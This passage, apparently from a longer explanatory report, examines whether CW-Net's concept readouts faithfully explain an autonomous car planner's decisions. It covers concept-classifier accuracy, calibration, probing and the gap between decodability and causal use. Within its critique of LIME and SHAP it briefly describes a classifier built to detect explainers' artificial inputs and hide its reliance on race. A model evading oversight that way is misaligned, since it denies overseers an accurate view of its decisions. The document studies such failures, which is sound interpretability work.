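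In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) question what the accuracy of these models shows. They replaced the learned concept directions with meaningless random ones and still obtained competitive accuracy. To see how this can happen, suppose an embedding has two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the values 0.3a + 0.8b and 0.4b − 1.1a. A final layer that receives both values can solve for a and b, then do whatever the original network did with them. More generally, Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that if embeddings vary along only m independent directions, then under some further assumptions, m random concepts are enough to recover the original prediction exactly.

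They also identify two ways concept directions can go wrong even when the engineer starts from sensible labels. If the labelled images come from another collection, the concept may look different there, so a direction that picks out stripes on fabric may fail on zebras. If a vision-language model supplies the labels, it may repeat the same mistake, such as always reporting "clouds" together with "sky". Unlike random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many images, consistent ones pull the direction away from its intended meaning.

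*Concepts from Representations* (2026) works in the opposite order, first extracting directions from the network's embeddings and then using a multimodal language model to summarise and score them. It then selects a set of these concepts, rebuilds each embedding from a small number of them, and trains a linear layer on the rebuilt embeddings. This method doesn't depend on the network representing concepts that someone chose beforehand. But the language model has to find a name for each direction, and a planner may represent things that have no convenient name.

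### CW-Net's in-path version

The main version of CW-Net is a post-hoc bottleneck without a residual. The classifier C and the new reward layer R′ take the place of the old reward layer R, and H, G and E stay frozen. Kenny and colleagues trained C and R′ together on the mean of two losses:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_planner)

L_concept is the same loss that trains a parallel head. L_planner measures how badly the new rewards reproduce the choice of the original planner. A natural form for such a loss, if the original chose candidate k and r′ᵢ is the new reward for candidate i, is

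−log [exp(r′ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(r′ᵢ)]

which gets smaller as the new reward for k rises above the others.

CW-Net differs from the image classifiers of Yuksekgonul and colleagues in its training target. Their final layer learned from the correct answers, so it could become as accurate as the original network while making different mistakes. R′ learns from the planner's choices, including the bad ones. If the original planner brakes on an empty road, L_planner penalises R′ for driving on. Engineers want R′ to reproduce the planner's faults so that the explanation can reveal them.

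In Koh and colleagues' terms, this is joint training with λ set to about 1, but it applies only to the last part of the network. L_planner can change C but not the embeddings.

The parked-vehicle example, where the car could stop, creep forward or swing out, shows how the new rewards work. Suppose that R′ is the value for CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") plus twice the value for ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle"), with no weight given to cyclists. The weights are invented, as are the concept values for the two candidates that the car rejects.

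| Candidate | CLOSE | ASV | New reward | New reward if ASV were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| Creep forward | 0.76 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Swing out | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The car stops because of ASV, which differs more than CLOSE between stopping and creeping forward and has twice the weight. CLOSE slightly favours creeping forward, and the car would do that if someone set ASV to zero for all three candidates. But the driver sees only the values for the chosen candidate, 72% for CLOSE and 35% for ASV, and would probably conclude that the car stopped because another vehicle was close. So even when every decision passes through the concepts, the concept with the highest percentage on the screen may not be the one that determined the choice. To identify that concept, an engineer would need the weights and the values for the other candidates.

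The idea of wrapping new layers around a finished network comes from the earlier prototype-wrapper network, or PW-Net, which Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) presented in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*. A prototype is an example situation that a person has chosen because its meaning is clear. PW-Net bases an agent's action on how closely the current situation resembles the prototypes, so it explains the action as "this is like that earlier case". An engineer has time to study such an example, but a driver has less time and would also have to work out how the two scenes are alike. A driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen does not have to make that comparison.

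### How much the driving changed

Replacing the reward layer could make the car drive worse, so Kenny and colleagues ran the original planner and CW-Net in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. In a closed loop, the simulated car goes where the planner sends it, so a bad choice affects every scene that follows. In their November 2024 text, they compare the planners in three types of scenario and describe the differences as less than 1%. Two of the differences they report are slightly larger, at 1.1% and 1.3%, and both favour CW-Net. Tomov repeats the "less than 1%" figure in his account of the *Nature* version.

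R′ learned to copy the original planner, which gives it no obvious way to become better. The two differences therefore more likely reflect how much scores can vary between two planners of about equal quality than an improvement from the concepts. If so, the simulation also couldn't have detected a real loss of half a percent.

Kenny and colleagues also measured ranker accuracy, which is how often CW-Net and the original planner rank the same trajectory first. They report values of 0.94 and 0.95. R′ therefore reproduces most of the planner's choices from a handful of concept values, while picking at random from the 146 candidates would match less than 1% of them. But R′ changes about one choice in twenty, whereas a parallel head changes none. If a planner chose a new trajectory ten times a second, that would mean a different choice about every two seconds on average.

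Most of these differences may be harmless. Many of the 146 candidates are probably close to one another, and swapping one path for another a few centimetres away makes no practical difference. But such a swap lowers ranker accuracy as much as a failure to brake does. If CW-Net differed from the original in 60 choices out of 1,000, its score would be 0.94 whether all 60 were tiny swaps or five of them were decisions to drive on where the original would have stopped. It would help to know how far apart the two chosen trajectories were, and how often one planner braked when the other didn't.

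It would also help to know where the disagreements happen. Most driving data consists of ordinary scenes, so a copy can score well by getting those right. Drivers need explanations mainly in strange scenes, such as the stop beside the traffic cone, on which C and R′ have had the least training. An average over all scenes could hide much lower agreement in the strange ones.

High agreement also doesn't show that the concept values represent the concepts they are labelled with. R′ needs only one number per candidate to copy the planner's ranking, and C can lower L_planner by encoding that number in the concept values in any form. The concept loss pushes the values towards the labels, but the ranker accuracy doesn't show how much each loss influenced them.

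MIT News describes the explanations as faithful to the vehicle's decisions without altering its driving performance. The simulation results support this for average performance, but not for each individual decision. Whether this matters depends on which planner is driving. In the traffic cone test, the in-path version drove the car, so its concepts belonged to the planner that was braking. If a company kept its original planner on the road and used CW-Net only to explain it, about one explanation in twenty would concern a trajectory the car wasn't following. An engineer could catch these cases by running R alongside R′ and hiding the explanation whenever the two disagreed. Letting CW-Net drive would also remove the problem, but the company would have to repeat its safety tests on the new planner.

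## How accurate are the concept readings?

CW-Net copies the original planner's choices about 19 times out of 20, but it predicts the concept labels far less well. In their November 2024 text, Kenny and colleagues tested the classifier on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that they had kept out of training. Averaged over the concepts in two such datasets, the results were:

| Measure | What it counts | Mean |
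|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that were correct | 0.54 |
| Precision | Share of the classifier's "yes" answers that were correct | 0.23 |
| Recall | Share of the true cases that the classifier found | 0.77 |
| F1 | Precision and recall combined | 0.31 |

F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only if both are high. On average, the classifier found most of the scenes that had a given label, but more than three quarters of its positive answers were wrong.

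The F1 score was 0.82 for SLOW, 0.17 for CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") and 0.00 for BIKE ("close to cyclist"). Even the score for SLOW may not reflect skill, because F1 depends on how common a label is. If a share b of all cases has the label, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 2b / (1 + b). For a label that applies to 70% of cases, this is 0.82, the same as the score for SLOW.

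All of these figures are for the in-path version. The 2024 text has no table for the parallel head, which might do somewhat better because its training doesn't trade concept accuracy against driving performance. The figures may also be out of date. MIT News claims that the large training set behind the version in *Nature* lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, while The Rundown AI reports that the published paper's supplement still shows errors in concept classification. Neither gives accuracy figures. More data should help most with rare concepts, if the planner's embeddings contain them.

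### What a positive reading is worth

The scores for CLOSE were 0.10 for precision, 0.81 for recall and 0.45 for accuracy. From these we can work out how often the label applied and how often the classifier reported it. Let b again be the share of cases with the label. The classifier found 0.81b of them. Since only one in ten of its positive answers was right, it must have given 8.1b positive answers, of which 7.29b were false alarms. It also missed 0.19b. The errors add up to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so

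7.29b + 0.19b = 0.55, and b ≈ 0.074.

In a thousand held-out cases, that gives roughly:

| | Labelled CLOSE | Not labelled CLOSE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports CLOSE | 60 | 536 | 596 |
| Classifier does not report it | 14 | 390 | 404 |
| Total | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

These counts are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores, but the rounding doesn't change the overall picture. About 7% of cases were truly CLOSE, and the classifier labeled about 60% of cases CLOSE. A classifier that never predicted CLOSE would have been right 93% of the time, and one that always predicted it would have had an F1 of 0.14, not far below CW-Net's 0.17.

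Suppose a driver could see this classifier's answers on a screen while driving on similar roads. Before she looks, the chance that the label applies is about 7%. It rises to 10% if the screen shows CLOSE and falls to about 3.5% if it doesn't. The absence of CLOSE is therefore more informative than its presence, though most drivers would probably assume the opposite. The message would also be on for 60% of the drive, which would make it easy to ignore.

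False alarms also matter to anyone using the display to explain why the car stopped. If CLOSE is on in 60% of ordinary scenes, it will often be on when the car stops for some unrelated reason. A change in the reading is better evidence than its level, especially if the reading falls just as the car starts to move. Averaging the readings over a few seconds, as Kenny and colleagues do in some of their plots, removes flicker but not these false alarms. If the planner's embedding of an ordinary scene resembles those of CLOSE scenes, the false alarm will last as long as the scene does.

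Some of the 536 false alarms may be reasonable answers that the labels count as wrong. The cutoff for "close" is a matter of choice, and a strict one would exclude scenes in which most people would call the other vehicle close. An engineer could check this by watching recordings of a hundred false alarms. If half of them showed a vehicle near the car, the real precision would be above 50%, and the labels would need more work than the classifier.

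### What the percentages mean

The car's screen shows percentages, but precision and recall require yes-or-no readings, so an engineer has to choose a cut-off, commonly 50%, and count every reading above it as a "yes".

A classifier is calibrated if its percentages match how often the label applies. Among all the scenes where it outputs 72%, about 72% should have the label. Engineers usually check this by sorting the readings into bands, such as 70 to 80%, and comparing the average reading in each band with the share of cases that really had the label. The expected calibration error sums up the differences:

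ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |average reading in band k − share labelled in band k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in band k and N is the total number of cases. For a rare concept, the overall error can be misleadingly low, because most readings may be correctly near zero and the few high readings, which are the ones a driver notices, hardly affect it. It is better to look at the high bands separately.

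Focal loss would tend to make a reading of 72% too low, but the held-out scores for CLOSE suggest that its readings were far too high. The label applied to only 10% of the cases counted as a "yes", and if the cut-off was 50%, all of those cases had readings of at least 50%.

One possible reason is that CLOSE was more common in the training data than in the held-out data. A classifier learns how common a label is along with what it looks like, and carries both over to new scenes. If t is the label's share in training and b its share on the road, an engineer can correct the odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) like this:

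corrected odds = displayed odds × [b / (1 − b)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

Suppose half of the training examples were CLOSE, but only 7% of scenes on the road are. A reading of 72% corresponds to odds of 2.57. Multiplying by the odds on the road, 0.07/0.93, gives corrected odds of 0.19, or a probability of about 16%. The driver would see 16% instead of 72%, with no change to the planner or the classifier.

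A correction like this makes the percentages more accurate, but it doesn't help the classifier tell scenes apart, because it shifts every reading without changing their order. In the table above, 81% of the CLOSE scenes were over the cut-off, and so were 58% of the others. A higher cut-off might remove many of the false alarms but miss more real cases. This trade-off depends on how much the two groups of readings overlap, which a single pair of precision and recall scores can't show.

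### Is the planner at fault, or the classifier?

Kenny and colleagues argue that poor separation between concepts is informative. If a classifier that reads frozen embeddings cannot separate scenes near a cyclist from other scenes, the planner may not separate them either, in which case the low score for BIKE has helped an engineer find a gap in the planner. On this view, a classifier that scored well by some other means would have hidden the problem.

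Low accuracy can mean that the frozen planner does not represent the concept, which is a good reason not to judge a concept head by accuracy alone. But this inference holds only if the classifier would have found the concept had it been there. A classifier can also fail because it has too few examples, a loss poorly suited to rare labels, the wrong cut-off, or inconsistent labels.

A bad score is stronger evidence that the planner lacks a concept when the head is well trained. As an invented example, suppose an engineer initially sees a 50% chance that the planner represents cyclists. If it doesn't, the head is certain to score badly. If it does, a well-trained head would still score badly 5% of the time, and a poorly trained one 60% of the time. After a bad score from the well-trained head, the chance that the planner lacks the concept is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.025), or about 95%. With the poorly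 trained head, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 63%, only a little above the initial 50%.

On their own, the low readings for cyclists could have been explained by the classifier's training, but a separate analysis showed that the conclusion about the planner was correct. No comparable check is available for CLOSE. Its F1 of 0.17 could mean that the planner barely distinguishes near vehicles from distant ones, which would be alarming, or merely that the classifier was badly tuned.

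An engineer can test the training method on a concept that the planner must contain. SLOW might work, if it refers to the car's own speed, because a planner can hardly compare trajectories without it. Its high score suggests that the method can extract at least one concept from these embeddings, but a method that works for a common label may fail for a rare one. A fairer test would remove SLOW examples until the label is as rare as BIKE, then retrain the head. If SLOW still scores high, rarity alone doesn't explain the failure on cyclists.

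It also helps to train the head on a tenth of the data, then a third, then all of it. If the score is still rising with all the data, the head needs more examples, and it is too early to draw conclusions about the planner. If the score levelled off early, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help.

### Comparing heads

The most direct way to locate the failure is to train similar heads on other inputs, using the same labels. One head could take the scene description s as input instead of the planner's embedding zᵢ. If that head predicts "close to another vehicle" well, the labels are consistent enough to learn and s contains the necessary information. A poor score on zᵢ then suggests that the planner lost that information or stored it in a form the head on zᵢ couldn't use.

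A second comparison uses an untrained encoder with the same structure as the planner's but random weights. A head can often predict simple properties from this encoder's output, because random weights transform the input without necessarily destroying the information in it. If a head does as well on the untrained encoder as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence that the planner learned anything about the concept.

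| Head on zᵢ | Head on scene description | Head on untrained encoder | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | The planner's training made the concept easier to read |
| Good | Good | Good | The concept was easy to read from the input anyway |
| Poor | Good | Either | The planner lost the concept or stores it in a complicated form |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The input, the labels or the head's training is at fault |

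The scene description is a collection of objects, maps and routes, so a head that reads it needs more layers than one that reads a finished embedding. Those layers give it an advantage unrelated to the information in its input, so an engineer should also try extra layers in the head on zᵢ before attributing a gap in accuracy to the planner. The engineer should also test two versions of the scene description, one with everything the perception system detects and one with only the features the planner receives. The Rundown AI notes that perception had detected the cyclist in the road test, but the planner was not configured to take cyclists as input. A head on the full description would probably have recognised the cyclist, while a head on the planner's input features would not, and this difference would have shown where the information was lost.

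A good score on zᵢ also needs checking, because a powerful head may be doing most of the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes on language models. In one of the usual tasks, the probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. In the matching control task, every distinct word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. Nothing about grammar can help with random labels, so a probe that does well must have memorised which word goes with which label. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

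selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In an invented example, a multilayer head scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.85 on the control, so its selectivity is only 0.05. A linear head scores 0.86 and 0.50, so its selectivity is 0.36. The linear head's accuracy is slightly lower, but it is much better evidence that the embedding holds the concept. When selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

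Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes (which multiply two embeddings together) were the most selective, even after the size of the multilayer probes was limited. The multilayer probes lost little accuracy when reduced to ten hidden units. But they were the most accurate on a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which others. The embeddings evidently contained some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probes couldn't read. A planner may store "approaching stopped vehicle" in the same way, so a linear head's failure alone doesn't show that the concept is missing.

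Training both linear and multilayer probes gives a clearer answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports results for two sets of small sequence-processing networks that learned from different training targets. In the first set, linear probes did well and multilayer probes slightly better, scoring 0.961 and 0.969 respectively in one layer, and 0.804 and 0.852 in another network. In the second set, linear probes scored 0.560 and 0.572 in two layers, while multilayer probes scored lower, at 0.525 and 0.517. When a more powerful probe finds nothing extra, it is less likely that the information is present but hard to read.

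Control tasks need some adaptation for driving because road scenes hardly ever recur exactly. Words do recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label and reuse it in a new sentence. If an engineer shuffled the concept labels among scenes and then tested on new scenes, any head would score at chance, however well it could memorise. *Refit the Probe* used this kind of shuffling, moving the labels of whole sequences to other sequences. On a task about odd and even counts, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. Such a result rules out luck and faults in the test procedure, but it reveals little about how much a probe could memorise.

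Because stretches of road recur across drives, an engineer could give each stretch a random label, train a head to predict it from the planner's embeddings, and test the head on other drives along the same roads. If the head succeeds, it can recognise places. A concept head trained on the same embeddings might then predict "approaching stopped vehicle" partly by recognising junctions where vehicles often wait, and it would score well on held-out drives as long as they came from the same part of town.

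*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a difficulty with the method. On part-of-speech tagging, selectivity was about 41 points for a linear probe, 24 for a multilayer probe, and lowest for the paper's own approach, which adds a learned prompt to the language model. Other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings cannot encode random labels, and that success on the control task must therefore be due to the probe alone. If that were true, a probe should be able to learn the control task from any embeddings. But an embedding that identifies each word makes it easier to learn a random label for each word. Similarly, an embedding that records the car's location would make the road-stretch task easy even for a modest head. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, and running the same control on the untrained encoder would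 help show whether the head or the embedding is responsible.

### Readings in unfamiliar places

Held-out scenes usually come from the same kind of driving as the training scenes. But Kenny and colleagues ran their road tests on a closed course and a private lot, where the planner and the classifier may behave differently.

Even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the chance that a reading is correct would depend on how often the label applies. The classifier reported CLOSE in 81% of the scenes that had the label and 58% of those that did not. At those rates, a report of CLOSE would be right about 58% of the time in a crowded parking lot where the label applies half the time, but about 1.4% of the time on an open track where it applies 1% of the time. A driver who learned to trust the display in the parking lot would usually be misled by a report of CLOSE on the track.

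The classifier's error rates probably change from one setting to another. The held-out results for BIKE imply that it reported a cyclist in about 79% of cases, almost always wrongly, yet on the test course its reading stayed below 1% beside a real cyclist. If the same classifier produced both results, its readings must have responded to some difference between the two settings other than the presence of a cyclist. That would fit with a planner that received no useful information about cyclists. In that case, the classifier could only base its readings on whatever else was in the embedding.

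Developers who use probes to monitor large language models have run into similar problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on probes for Google's models, reports that the probes struggle with very long inputs and conversations with many turns. It adds that this is perhaps unsurprising, because language models themselves have difficulty with such inputs and the probes work directly on the models' internal states. A probe's failure on unfamiliar input may therefore originate in the underlying network. The same could happen in a car, where the planner may produce a poor embedding of an unusual scene and cause the concept head to misread it.

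Some probes hold up better when the test material changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a language model had mixed up which facts belonged to which entity, then tested them without retraining on material with changes such as new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of interfering information. Across six models, the probes kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the models' own confidence (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). The weakest case was OLMoE-1B-7B, where the probe had the smallest advantage on familiar material and did worse than the model's own confidence on unfamiliar material. These changes were controlled and made one at a time, whereas a car that moves from public roads to a test track meets many changes at once.

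A company that wants to use a concept head in a new place could label a few hundred scenes from there and measure precision, recall and calibration again. It would have to stage some scenes for rare concepts, since a few hundred ordinary ones might not include a single cyclist. It could also measure how far each new embedding lies from the training embeddings and hide the percentages when the distance is unusually large. Drivers would then get no explanation in some of the strange situations where they most want one, but a blank screen is less likely to mislead them than a precise but unsupported percentage.

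## Can a concept be readable without driving the decision?

Suppose a parallel head passes every accuracy test, so that it displays "approaching stopped vehicle" whenever there is one and at no other time. A driver who sees the message as the car brakes will probably take it as the reason. Spelled out, her inference is:

1. The concept is decodable from the embedding z, because the head predicts it correctly.
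2. The reward layer R computes the decision from z and nothing else.
3. Therefore the planner made the decision because of the concept.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because z can hold information that R doesn't use. For example, a bank officer may decide on a loan from the applicant's file alone, and the file may contain her date of birth, without her age affecting the decision.

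The inference needs another premise: that the choice would have been different if the concept's representation in z had been different. A concept that meets this condition is used as well as decodable. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which deals with systems that recognise the intentions of drones, states the gap between the two as a proposition. A classifier can recover a property M from a representation even though, for all values m₁ and m₂,

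P(output | do(M = m₁)) = P(output | do(M = m₂)).

Here do(M = m) means setting M to the value m rather than observing that value. The proposition proves only that such cases exist. Experiments are needed to measure how common they are in trained networks.

### A planner with two numbers

In this example, a planner has two candidates, each embedded as two numbers. The second number is the concept "approaching stopped vehicle", and the first stands for everything else the planner represents. The reward is the sum of the two numbers, weighted by w. The head outputs the second number, so it is perfectly accurate in every row below. The last two columns show the result of setting the concept to zero for both candidates.

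| Role of the concept | z₁ | z₂ | w | Rewards | Choice | Rewards, concept at 0 | Choice, concept at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 and 1 | First | 2 and 1 | First |
| Counted equally | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 and 2 | First | 2 and 1 | First |
| Decisive | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 and 4 | Second | 2 and 1 | First |

When R doesn't use the concept, changing the concept has no effect. When R weights it equally for both candidates, changing it lowers both rewards by 1, and the car still takes the first candidate. The choice depends on the concept only in the bottom row.

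The embeddings in the top two rows are identical, and only the weights of R differ. Training the head doesn't involve R, so a head trained on those embeddings would learn the same thing and get the same score in both cases. We therefore can't determine which of the two planners we have from the head's accuracy.

Real embeddings leave much more room for unused information. If R is a single linear layer that maps an embedding of 100 numbers to one reward, the embedding can change in 99 independent directions without changing the reward. A head could read an accurate concept from any of those directions.

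### Why this path and not another

The middle row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because planners choose between candidates within one scene. For a linear reward, the gap between two candidates is

r₁ − r₂ = Σⱼ wⱼ (z₁ⱼ − z₂ⱼ),

so a number that is the same for both drops out, whatever its weight. In the decisive row, the second candidate wins by 2. The concept contributes 3 to that gap and the first number contributes −1. In the middle row, the first candidate wins by 1 and the concept contributes nothing.

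Many scenario labels describe the whole scene, so their readings may barely differ between candidates. DriveIRL's training also gives the planner no reason to weight such a concept sensibly. If the human driver's path was candidate k, and cᵢ is the concept's value for candidate i, then the derivative of the training objective with respect to the concept's weight is

∂ log P(τₖ | s) / ∂w = cₖ − Σᵢ P(τᵢ | s) cᵢ.

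If every candidate has the same value c, this is c − c = 0, so training on such scenes doesn't change the weight. An engineer who plotted the winning reward against the concept reading might then find a strong relationship, but it would result from arbitrary starting weights and could not have affected any choice.

A driver who asks why the car stopped usually means why it stopped instead of driving on, so an explanation should compare the chosen path with an alternative. The display could show "approaching stopped vehicle: 80% for stopping, 30% for driving on". The highest-scoring candidate that keeps moving would be a better alternative than the runner-up. With 146 candidates, the runner-up may often be almost the same path as the chosen stop, so the percentages would hardly differ.

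The comparison guards against concepts that R counts equally, but a concept that R ignores can also differ between candidates. The comparison can mislead in the other direction too, if R isn't linear. Suppose the reward is

r = speed − 2 × speed × c,

with speeds of 2 and 1 and a concept value of 1 for both candidates. The rewards are −2 and −1, so the car takes the slower path. With the concept at zero they would be 2 and 1, and it would take the faster one. The concept has the same value for both candidates and still determines the choice.

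Something similar can happen before the embedding reaches R. The encoder E may already have used the stopped vehicle to work out a collision risk for each path, and that risk would be part of the first number in the example. The vehicle would then affect the choice through the first number, and the number that the head reads would have no further role. Setting the number that the head reads to zero would change nothing, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the planner had ignored the vehicle.

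### A head that detects something else

A concept head learns whatever predicts its labels, which may not be the concept itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this as a separate reason why accuracy doesn't show causal relevance. For example, a probe for parts of speech can partly rely on how common each word is.

Suppose the second number in the decisive row actually represents "junction ahead", and vehicles are waiting at nine out of ten junctions in the training data. A head that reads this number will predict "approaching stopped vehicle" well. At an empty junction, the display will show a stopped vehicle and the car will stop. If an engineer sets the number to zero, the car will drive on. The planner does use the number that the head reads, but the head's label for it is wrong.

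Tomov writes that the planner beside the traffic cone was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle, but some other feature of the spot could have produced the reading. An engineer could test this by parking a vehicle in a place that doesn't look like one where vehicles usually stop. If the reading stayed low, the head would probably be detecting the kind of place rather than the vehicle. The difference matters to a driver who wants to know where the car will brake next.

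### What the probing experiments found

The best-known experiment on unused information comes from work on language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense was then useless for the task, because it never varied. They did the same for whether the subject, and then the object, was singular or plural. Afterwards they froze each network and trained a probe to predict the property from its sentence embeddings, using new sentences in which the property did vary. These are the probe's accuracies for one of their network types:

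| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The probe's scores are almost the same in both columns, although the networks in the first may well have used tense and those in the second did not need it for their task.

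Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers took from a system trained on other text. When they used random word embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again with hardly any difference between the two kinds of training. The planner in CW-Net starts from a symbolic description of the road, which already contains many of the facts that a concept label depends on. Some of those facts could reach z because no layer removed them.

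Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the c from the embeddings with accuracy well above chance. When they made the network smaller, it did the task just as well, but the probe became less accurate. A planner with a wide embedding may therefore hold more incidental information than a narrow one that drives equally well, and a concept head on the wide planner may be more accurate for that reason alone.

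These results show that accuracy can't establish use, but they don't show that decodable concepts usually go unused. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews findings on both sides. In one study, researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's internal states, which improved its performance on tests of subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read very accurately, often with little damage to the model's predictions. A third study found that models tended to rely more on a property when a probe could extract it easily. High accuracy from a simple head should therefore make us more confident that the planner uses the concept, though none of these studies gives a figure we could apply to a car.

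*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small, two-layer networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information had almost no effect on performance. Probes could also read which bracket had been opened last and not yet closed, and here cutting a single connection made performance collapse. Probing alone therefore did not distinguish the variable the network used from the one it didn't. The paper leaves open whether larger networks behave the same way.

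Whether a readable concept affects the decision also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the embedding that represented the objects, but swapping those parts for ones from another image didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. The final-layer result weakens the argument that a head just before R must be close to the decision. The middle-layer result means that a low concept reading doesn't prove the concept was irrelevant.

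A single probe can also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's internal state into separate features and compares the ones a probe uses with the ones the model uses. Deleting the shared features changed the model's output much more often than deleting an equal number of features that only the probe used. A parallel head could likewise be partly faithful if only some of the evidence behind "close to cyclist" also affected the reward.

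How an engineer fits the head can also matter. A probe fitted by ordinary least squares can put large weights on small variations in the embedding if that helps predict the labels. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that such probes predicted their targets well, but changing the network along the directions they found did not have the expected effect. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed this test when the researchers chose the penalty's strength for that purpose. These probes predicted quantities, whereas a concept head predicts categories, but the result suggests that an engineer shouldn't choose between heads on accuracy alone.

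Even a well-fitted probe may work differently from one model to the next. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes found relevant information in two models that handle images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the internal state along the probe's direction had the intended selective effect in Chameleon-7B, but not in BAGEL's image-understanding path, even when the researchers removed information along several directions at once. They think the information there is entangled with the model's general abilities. A company therefore can't safely assume that a head that proved faithful on one planner will be faithful on the next.

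*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports the most worrying pattern for a driver. On questions about cause and effect, a linear probe could recover the right answer from a language model's internal state more often than the model gave that answer in its own yes-or-no output. The probe's answer also reversed when the causal direction in the question was reversed, so it wasn't just responding to the wording. The equivalent in a car would be a planner whose embedding clearly encodes a cyclist but whose reward layer doesn't use that information.

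*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence from neuroscience that researchers can decode the category of an object someone sees from activity across much of the visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation in several disciplines, makes the general point that information a system could use may play no part in how it does its task.

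None of these experiments involved a driving planner, but they still give grounds to expect evidence from anyone who presents a parallel head's reading as a reason for the planner's decision.

### The defence from LIME and SHAP

Kenny and colleagues concede that the parallel variant may be less faithful, but in their November 2024 text they add that there is "ample evidence" that such explanations are often faithful. They cite the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining a trained model.

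LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which features mattered near that input. SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), takes the difference between the model's output and its average output, and divides it among the input features. Each feature's share depends on how much the output changes, on average, when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

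LIME and SHAP attribute an output to input features, such as a person's income or a patch of an image, and neither uses a trained concept classifier. More importantly, both change the input and observe what the model does. Training a parallel head involves neither step, so even if LIME and SHAP were perfectly faithful, that would not be evidence about the head.

The faithfulness of LIME and SHAP is also in doubt. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that used race to judge real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs these methods create. The explanations could then point to harmless features and hide the role of race. Because the classifier was designed to fool the methods, this shows that they can fail badly but not how often they fail on ordinary models. A lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable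 Artificial Intelligence* course (2025) lists further problems with methods that explain a model after training. They may explain the model wrongly, which adds a second source of error to the model's own, and they often disagree with each other.

SHAP can also correctly explain a candidate's reward without showing whether a concept affected the choice. For a linear reward, it credits each number with its weight times its distance from the average. In the middle row of the example, the concept has a weight of 1 and a value of 1. If its average over many scenes is 0.1, SHAP credits it with 0.9 of the chosen candidate's reward. That credit is accurate, but the concept could not have changed the choice. To see this, an engineer would have to apply SHAP to the difference in reward between two candidates, where the concept's credit would be zero.

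Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that a network doesn't directly use the concepts a method extracts from it after training, so the method can only estimate how important they were. They built an image classifier in which the concepts' contributions add up to the final score. In one image, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score for "school bus", whereas a parallel head's percentages are not shares of the reward.

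Kenny and colleagues would have done better to cite the probing studies, some of which found that networks used what probes could read. The position of their head also helps their case a little, because z must contain everything R needs to rank the candidates. But the evidence supports saying that networks sometimes use what probes can read, not that they often do. Kenny told MIT News that the published system's guarantees come from how CW-Net makes decisions, an argument that applies only to the in-path version.

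### Should anyone explain a black box?

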